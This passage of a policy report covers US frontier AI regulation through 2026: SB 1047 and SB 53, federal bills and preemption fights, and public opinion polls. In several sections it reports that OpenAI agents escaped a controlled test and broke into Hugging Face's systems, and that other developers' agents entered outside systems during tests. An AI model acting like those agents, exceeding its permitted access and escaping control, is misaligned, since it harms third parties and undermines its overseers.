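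Bold Decision first told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. It then described the bill without mentioning safety or giving any argument in favour. The description also misstated who would have to pay penalties. Under the final bill, a developer could face a $20 million penalty for a first violation only if it had spent at least $200 million on computing for one model, which few small start-ups could afford. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question drew on the bill's own language about penalties. Even so, fewer than half of respondents opposed the bill.

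AIPI's wording in July was fairer but not neutral. Respondents heard that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound unreasonable. They were also not given the argument for regulating how AI is used. The bill's co-sponsors reported even higher support, at 77% in California and 80% nationally. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) gave those figures without the questions. Voters in other states also had less reason to worry about companies leaving California.

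The joint poll deserves the most weight. Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, was then a researcher at the Mercatus Center and sceptical of regulating AI, so he had good reason to insist on the best arguments against the bill. Support was still more than twice as high as opposition.

The lead shrank when respondents learned who was on each side. Supporters included Hinton, Bengio, Musk and a large service-workers' union, and critics included Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor. Between the first question and this one, support fell from 68% to 50% among Democrats and from 53% to 47% among Republicans. Some Democrats may have followed Pelosi, but the question also gave new arguments about start-ups, which may explain part of the drop.

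Many people's opinions of the bill were probably weak. In AIPI's July poll, 59% supported it, but only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it, and 38% were unsure. Almost half said a representative's support for the bill would not affect their own vote.

The polls' results also differed on who should regulate AI. Bold Decision found that 51% preferred federal policies and 25% preferred state ones. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted only federal rules. These results are compatible, because a person can prefer a federal law and still want a state law if there isn't one.

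### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences. He also thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act.

He objected first that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so the public could get a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting.

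The objections that the bill was too narrow and that it was too broad are consistent if the right test is how people use a model, as Ng believed. But Newsom overstated the burden on basic functions. A shop that put a covered model on its website would not have become a developer under the bill, and the model's maker would not have had to file a new compliance statement for each such product.

Newsom also wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. That is hard to do while also acting before a catastrophe, because companies hold much of the evidence. Disclosure rules address this by giving the state information without first requiring it to decide which models are too dangerous. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers led by Li, whose start-up had raised $230 million, to propose new guardrails, according to Fortune (2024).

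### SB 53 and the laws of 2026

The working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation, without endorsing a particular bill. Li had called SB 1047's threshold arbitrary, but she evidently did not object to every duty on frontier developers.

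Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. Legislators narrowed it further before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, their changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
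|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Published; developer must also take reasonable care | Published; developer must follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban, but a transparency report |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
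| Outside audit | Yearly | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million |
| New board | Yes | No |

The biggest change is in the second row. Under SB 1047, the state could have sued a developer for carelessness even if the company had followed its own plan. SB 53 mainly holds developers to what they have promised, so a company that makes modest promises faces less legal risk.

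Newsom's two main objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53, which selects models by size regardless of how people use them. Because SB 53 has no cost test, it can even cover cheaper models than SB 1047 would have, including Models A and B if their developers have enough revenue. Newsom could apparently accept special rules for large models when the duties were light. This suggests that the severity of SB 1047 mattered more to its defeat than his message implied, although by the time of SB 53 he also had the working group's report and another year of evidence.

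Public opinion does not explain what the legislature left out of SB 53. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, the new regulator was the least popular part of SB 1047, with 53% in favour. A shutdown capability had 73% support and liability for catastrophic harm had 70%, but SB 53 contains neither. Companies objected to liability much more than the public did.

Most participants could therefore agree that frontier developers should disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers, but they disagreed about whether the state should judge if a model was safe enough to release. Anthropic supported the narrower bill, but the committee's analysis records opposition from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA opposed it unless legislators amended it further. That August, OpenAI (2025)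 wrote to Newsom that similar regulation would have held back California's aerospace industry during the Space Race.

New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and Illinois's yearly audit had both been in SB 1047.

In September 2026, Newsom signed further laws on frontier AI, this time with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. One of them, SB 813, began as a plan for private bodies under state supervision to certify developers against safety standards. In a letter, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Lessig and others had called an early version the best-designed model yet. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also signed. OpenAI's support for state laws was a change from 2024, when it insisted that frontier models should be regulated at the federal level.

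## Policymakers and the fight over state AI laws

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it wanted Congress to write the rules for frontier models. By December 2026 Congress had not written any, but its members had argued at length about whether to let states write their own. Most of the evidence about what policymakers think comes from that debate, because researchers have rarely surveyed them.

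### Surveys of people in or near government

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They knew of only one earlier survey of US policymakers on AI, which asked 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars. The nonprofit CivicPulse drew random samples in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and again a year later. The first wave produced 524 complete responses, and the second produced 504 from a different group of officials.

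| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All local officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Support rose 18 points overall, well outside the margin of error of about six points for the change. It seems to have grown faster among Republicans. The gap between the two parties' increases looks too large to be chance in the raw percentages, but it was not statistically significant in the researchers' regression, which used the full five-point scale of answers and corrected for multiple comparisons.

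Hatz and colleagues found a significant change only in answers to the general question, not in support for any specific policy. However, each official saw only five of the 15 policies, so the survey could have missed a modest change. The popular policies mostly concerned how people use AI. Across both years, 80% of officials wanted stricter data privacy rules, 72% wanted regulation to ensure that deployed systems are safe, robust and fair, and 52% wanted audits of hiring software for bias.

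Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of what AI would do but disagreed about what the government should do. This suggests that Republicans' lower support had more to do with their view of government than with their view of AI. Fifty-four percent of all officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the AI agents of 2026. Its questions were also about AI in general, and Hatz and colleagues caution that it may not reflect the views of state or federal policymakers.

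A newer but much smaller survey deals more directly with frontier AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the responses of 111 national-security professionals, collected between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Most (87%) had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. The think tank's policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions, but the Future of Life Institute had an obvious interest in the results.

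The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, reports that 93% (39) of the 42 people who completed the cybersecurity section favoured mandatory regulations to reduce cybersecurity risks from AI. If these 42 people were a random sample of cybersecurity specialists in government, the true share could plausibly be between 81% and 98%. A bigger concern is that almost all of the survey's respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they may not be typical of national-security officials. "Mandatory regulations" could also refer just as easily to rules requiring power companies to secure their networks as to rules for frontier developers.

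The survey defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths. Among respondents who answered both questions, 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept in pursuit of American leadership in AI. This group can include people who thought a catastrophe was unlikely, such as someone who estimated the chance at 1% and would accept no more than 1%. 40% of respondents put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% or more. If both percentages describe roughly the same people, at least a fifth of them put the chance below 5% but still at or above their limit.

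Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The press release apparently reports this median as the share of respondents who expected that outcome. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Tkeshelashvili is sure that the summer's incidents would have changed the results.

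Many of the limits these professionals supported apply to particular uses of AI. Nearly all (96%) thought only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 70% backed a ban on autonomous military action. Someone who opposes special rules for frontier models could agree with both. The survey is good evidence that some experienced officials think the danger is serious, but weaker evidence about which laws they want.

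### The vote of 99 to 1

In 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that they added an exemption for state laws with criminal penalties, and that Luz Rivas, a Democrat, tried and failed to remove the moratorium. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

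The moratorium covered almost any state law written specifically for AI, including laws on deepfakes or hiring software, so the vote doesn't show near-unanimous support for special rules for frontier AI. According to LawAI, the moratorium would have replaced those state laws with "essentially nothing". A senator who wanted to regulate only uses of AI had as much reason to vote against it as one who wanted to license frontier models. So did a senator who disliked AI regulation but thought each state should decide for itself.

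No state had yet enacted a law on frontier AI either. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and did not sign SB 53 until that September. The moratorium would have prevented such laws, but at the time it would have overridden only laws on other subjects.

Two Republicans' later bills also show that the vote is a poor guide to policymakers' views on regulating frontier AI. Jay Obernolte, a congressman from California, supported the moratorium but a year later co-wrote the leading federal bill to regulate frontier developers. Marsha Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee, voted to remove the moratorium but later drafted a bill to override state laws with "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

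The vote shows that almost no senator would publicly defend a decade without state AI laws when Congress had nothing to replace them with. It did not measure support for rules on frontier AI. A majority that large could have passed such rules, but the Senate had passed none by December 2026.

### Preemption without a statute

Supporters of preemption soon tried again. In November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). President Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). On December 11, he signed Executive Order 14365 without a new law from Congress.

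An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal agencies and attach conditions to some federal money. This one told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off money left over from a federal programme for building broadband networks to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. The administration therefore has to persuade judges that a particular state law is invalid, or persuade the state to give it up.

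The White House followed on March 20, 2026, with a legislative framework in which it asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers of the industry association CCIA welcomed the framework, while EPIC called it "light on protection". In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

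By then Colorado had changed its law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both challenged the original Act in court, and in May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. No court had ruled on the suits, so it is hard to know how much they influenced legislators. The original law covered uses such as hiring, so this part of the campaign against state laws was an attack on use-based regulation.

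The administration opposed at least one state bill that did concern frontier AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah and a former Google sales manager, proposed HB 286, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California's law and put the heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and some would also have needed a plan to protect children who use their chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12, the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there.

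Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary election with 69.5% of the vote. One local primary is weak evidence of why people voted as they did, but his fight with the White House evidently did not turn most Republican voters there against him. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes similar pressure on Republicans in Florida.

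The administration has treated frontier models somewhat differently from other software. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The administration disagreed with Fiefia partly over whether states should act and partly over whether the duties should be binding. The word "unfixable" suggests that no amendment would have satisfied the administration, so it probably objected to any such state law rather than to particular clauses.

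### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, tried to settle both questions in one bill, the Great American AI Act, and released a 269-page draft on June 4, 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards.

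Two safety groups opposed the draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought the bill did not protect people enough to justify overriding the states. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). LawAI advised Congress to reject the draft but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

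Another protest came from 203 state legislators in 42 states, including Fiefia. They warned that technology companies would use the three-year freeze to get state laws struck down in court. The signers came from a wide range of states, but the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators. As with the researchers' open letters, the number of signatures does not show what share of all legislators agrees.

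On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its requirements, which include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, increase with the size of the developer. Scott Franklin, one of the Republican sponsors, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill also ties coverage to spending on AI research and development. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a similar spending test.

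Crowell & Moring note that the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". None of the three state laws goes that far. The bill would not require developers to get permission before starting these activities.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause was narrower than the one in the June draft. Under Section 9(b), a state could not add "new substantive obligations" of its own on how AI developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI and protect minors. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules on uses of AI without adding federal ones, whereas the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those rules in place and replace state duties on frontier developers with federal duties.

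### From a ceiling to a floor

After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, Trahan had less need to compromise on preemption. On November 19, she released a summary of a revised bill that switched to floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues report that she was also adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

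Suppose the final law gave developers five days to report a serious incident. California generally allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours. If the federal rule were a ceiling, the five-day deadline would apply in both states. If it were a floor, it would replace California's deadline but not New York's, and a company operating in both states would in practice have to report within 72 hours.

Comparing deadlines is easy, but laws usually differ in several ways at once. If New York had the shorter deadline and the federal law covered more kinds of incident, neither would clearly be "more protective". A court could compare the laws clause by clause and keep the stricter version of each clause, or compare them as a whole and keep one law. The first approach would protect the public more, and the second would be simpler for companies. The text of Trahan's revision had not appeared by late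 November, so nobody could check how it would handle this.

At a panel on December 1, Butler suggested that Congress instead match the strongest state protections and then rely on ordinary conflict preemption, under which federal law overrides a state law only where the two conflict. New York's 72-hour deadline would survive in the example, because a developer that meets it obeys both laws. Schruers told the same panel that preemption is not a goal in itself and that companies want one harmonised standard. If Congress adopted the strictest state rules, companies might get something close to that, but it would be a standard that many of them have lobbied against.

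### The rival federal proposals

Several other proposals would treat the most advanced AI as a special case. Three rely on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, or on a new agency.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirements | Federal government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Risk framework, audits, incident reports | Commerce Department can suspend development or use |
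| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Ability to shut systems down; incident reports within 15 days | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Cantwell's framework | Maria Cantwell (D) | Independent audits before release; prompt incident reports | NIST develops enforceable safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Mark Warner (D) | No software meant to bypass safety controls | NIST leads the testing of models |
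| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | No release of superintelligence; a pause in advanced development | The pause lasts until Congress sets up a safety agency |

Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles rather than a bill. According to the National Law Review's summary, they include enforceable standards and audits before release. If a developer could not release a model that failed its audit, her framework would amount to pre-deployment approval, with private auditors doing most of the reviewing. If the developer only had to disclose the result, the framework would be closer to Illinois's law.

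At the December 1 panel, Fiefia worried that audits would create conflicts of interest if companies choose and pay their own auditors. Schruers wanted legislators to define what an audit would measure and suggested that they borrow from established standards bodies, as Keith reports. His point matters for Cantwell's plan because auditors could do little until NIST finished the standards.

The AI Kill Switch Act revives an idea that California dropped after Newsom's veto. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It covers a system only if training it took more than $100 million of computing and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company could face penalties of $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

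As written, the bill might not have applied to the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents began the attack during an internal test, using an unreleased model. The revenue test could also exclude a new system during its first months on the market, when people know least about it, because it has no earnings from the previous year, unless the law counts it as a continuation of an older one. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power does cover development and internal use.

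Sanders and Casar's bill is the strictest in the table, but how strict depends on its definition of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The ban might cover few models or none if a model had to meet every criterion, but it could cover models that companies already sell if meeting one were enough. The Statement on Superintelligence had a much narrower target.

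Other members of Congress would rely on lawsuits. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. If an agent broke into a hospital by itself, prosecutors might have nobody to charge, but the developer could still be sued. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have a similar bill on AI agents. Under both proposals, liability depends on what the system does, not on how much computing its developer used, so a small company's agent could be covered too.

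### Two disagreements in both parties

Policymakers arguing over these bills disagree about whether frontier developers should have their own binding duties and about which government should write them. They often agree on one of these questions but not the other.

| Policymaker | Binding duties on frontier developers | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (R) | For | Against, in the three areas his bill covers |
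| Lori Trahan (D), since November 2026 | For | For |
| Ted Lieu (D) | For | For |
| Doug Fiefia (R) | For | For |
| Trump administration | Against | Against |

Obernolte and Trahan disagree only about state laws, but that disagreement endangered their bill. Obernolte and the administration agree about state laws but disagree about whether Congress should impose duties of its own. Fiefia's position is less settled than the table suggests, because he wants states to keep control of issues such as deepfakes and children's safety but told the December panel that the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He defends state laws on those risks mainly because Congress has not acted.

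Republicans disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, as well as about preemption. The White House wants voluntary measures and few state laws, while Republicans in Congress have sponsored audits, shutdown powers and lawsuits. Blackburn's draft would combine a single federal rulebook with a legal duty of care for AI developers and protections for children who use chatbots, which goes well beyond a "minimally burdensome" standard. The draft isn't limited to frontier AI, so she could be counted as supporting strict regulation but not special rules for frontier AI.

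Democrats mostly agree that AI companies need binding rules, but the National Law Review describes divisions over licensing, liability and taxes, with proposals ranging from NIST standards to federal charters like those for banks. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Scott Peters, also from California, supported the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid "a fifty-state patchwork", a phrase opponents of state regulation often use when warning about compliance costs. Trahan accepted a limit on state laws in July but rejected it in November. Her reasons are uncertain, because ARI had run advertisements in her state against the earlier version and the election also changed what she could hope to pass.

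Agreement on substance has not been enough to pass a law, either. Obernolte wrote a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and Lieu co-sponsored it. The 2023 frontier proposal, "AI as Normal Technology" and California's SB 53 all include whistleblower protection, so it has about as much support as any measure in this debate. The bill went to a House committee in May 2025, but by late November 2026 the committee had not taken it up for amendment and a vote.

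The new Congress will face the same obstacles. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives, even with every Democrat in favor. Supporters could lose some of those votes however they wrote the preemption provision, since a ceiling would lose Democratic votes and a floor has already put Obernolte's support in doubt.

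Some members of Congress are trying to act sooner. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before the session ended in January, and he, Trahan and other Democrats were drafting versions that leave stricter state laws in place. Leading House Democrats have also asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. That deadline is shorter than the general ones in California and New York, but it is voluntary. At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back to the Utah legislature next session.

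## Opinion during the incidents and election of 2026

Congress was still debating these bills at the time of the midterm elections on November 3, 2026. In the four months before the vote, AI companies disclosed break-ins by their own systems, and some of their leaders asked for slower progress. Polls from this period give some idea of whether these events changed people's opinions and whether those opinions affected their votes.

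### From the break-ins to the White House Accord

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew about it at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Agents from other leading developers also got into outside organisations' systems during tests.

In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within the next decade at more than 10%. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for tools to pace AI development. The heads of several frontier companies also backed a slowdown.

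President Trump rejected binding limits, arguing that slowing down would give China an advantage. He had called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). On September 29, he met technology executives at the White House, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump described it as a "constitution" that the companies would use to police themselves. The accord treats the leading AI companies as a special case, but it is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

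### What people thought before the break-ins

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% chose "too little".

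The Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated several of its questions between June 16 and July 19. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives both sets of answers, with changes calculated from unrounded figures.

| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
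| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

Only opposition to data centres clearly changed. The intervals for the other two answers include zero, so the apparent changes could be due to chance.

Most respondents (1,241) took part in both surveys. Comparing each person's earlier and later answers avoids the error that comes from sampling different people each time. Among these respondents, the share choosing "too little" rose by 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to +7.1. Demand for regulation may have grown slightly in the spring, but the data are also consistent with no change.

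The second survey ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so both surveys measured opinion before the public knew what the agents had done. Like Pew, the Annenberg centre asked about AI in general.

### Did concern rise in the autumn?

The clearest way to tell whether the summer's events affected opinion is to compare answers to an identically worded question before and after them. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative or positive effect on society. In the poll that ended September 20, 39% chose negative, up from 36% in August, and 11% chose positive.

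That rise does not exceed sampling error. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is:

1.96 × √(0.39 × 0.61/1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64/1,277) ≈ 3.8 points

Weighting would make it slightly larger. Each poll would have needed about 2,000 respondents for a three-point rise to be borderline statistically significant. The Straits Times noted that the 39% was the highest figure since March, but random variation would make some month the highest even if opinion were not changing. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) reports another reading from 2026, in which 35% chose negative and 10% positive.

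The August poll also came after OpenAI's disclosure, so comparing it with the September poll can show a reaction to the resignation and the calls for a slowdown, but not to the first break-in. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

In October, a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. The 57% is not directly comparable with the 39% who gave a negative answer in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, because about half of the respondents in that poll picked neither negative nor positive. Ipsos describes the majority view as "mixed". Almost everyone in the ABC poll took a side, including people who might have preferred a middle option.

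Figures on loss of control have the same problem. About 62% of respondents in a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI could get out of control. Opinion seemed similar in August 2025, when Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. The questions are too different to form a trend, so the lower figure in 2026 than in 2025 does not mean that people had become less worried. But most Americans were clearly worried about powerful AI long before any agent broke into Hugging Face.

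This may be why the polls changed so little after the break-ins. The question offered only three answers, so someone who already thought in March that the government had done too little could only give the same answer again, however alarmed they had become. Asking how strongly people held their views might have shown a change.

The ABC poll came closest to the subject of the break-ins because it asked about particular dangers. It found that 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than saw a high risk of many jobs being lost (65%), people becoming unable to make decisions without AI (62%), greater inequality (54%) or human extinction (33%). There is no earlier reading, so the poll can't show whether the summer's events raised the figure for hacking.

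Hacking is one of the dangers that the 2023 proposal and the state laws on frontier AI address, so this answer is more relevant than most to the question of special rules. Respondents may have been thinking of criminals, though, rather than AI agents acting by themselves. In its September poll with YouGov, CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, and even more worried about people using models to harm others.

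### Support for slowing down

Several polls asked about the pace of AI development, a topic closer to the debate over frontier models than hiring software or medical records. CBS News found that Americans generally wanted to slow it down. Reuters and Ipsos found that 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

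The difference between 55% and 64% is not evidence that opinion shifted between September and October. Almost a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. The questions also differ in substance. A person can think AI is developing too fast and still doubt that slowing it would help.

People who want a slowdown do not necessarily want a law, since companies could slow down by agreement. But 73% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. CBS News found that people wanted companies and the government to manage AI together. Both polls ended more than a week before the White House Accord, so they did not measure reactions to it, but they suggest that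 many people would consider a voluntary promise insufficient.

Trump's argument about China did not persuade most respondents to put speed first. When asked to choose, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% thought the opposite. In the AP-NORC poll, which let people rate each goal separately, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. Neither poll described the consequences of falling behind.

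### Differences by party and age

Democrats were more worried than Republicans in every poll that published a breakdown.

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little, February–March | 77% | 61% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Government has done too little, June–July | 80% | 61% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
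| AI is developing too fast, October | About 75% | Not given | About 50% | Los Angeles Times |
| AI is bad for society, October | 63% | 58% | 47% | ABC News |
| High risk of human extinction from AI, October | 40% | 34% | 24% | ABC News |

(The Annenberg centre's press release gives 72% for independents in the spring, apparently because it grouped respondents differently.)

On most of these questions, the share of people who are worried differs by party, but about half or more of Republicans are worried too, except about extinction. CBS News concluded that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship", which fits its own results better than it fits the 25-point gap in the AP-NORC poll.

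AI still divides Americans less than most political issues. In the spring, the Annenberg centre asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. More people answered "about the same" on AI regulation (24%) than on any other issue.

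Young adults were the most pessimistic. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled, especially among young adults, after improving for two years.

Young people were more pessimistic about AI than older people, but not much more supportive of regulation. In the Annenberg centre's summer survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But 74% of the younger group and 70% of the older group thought the government had done too little, a difference well within the margin of error of about ten points. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, young voters had been less supportive of mandatory review than other voters. Some young people may expect AI to turn out badly whatever the government does.

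### How AI was both a major factor and almost nobody's main one

After the election, commentators could cite some figures showing that AI had mattered to most voters and others showing that it had mattered to hardly any. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes AI data centres as a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* gives the exact shares from NBC's exit poll. Data centres were "crucial" to the congressional vote of 23% of voters and a "major" factor for another 33%, a total of 56%.

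By contrast, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a Newsweek event on November 10 that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

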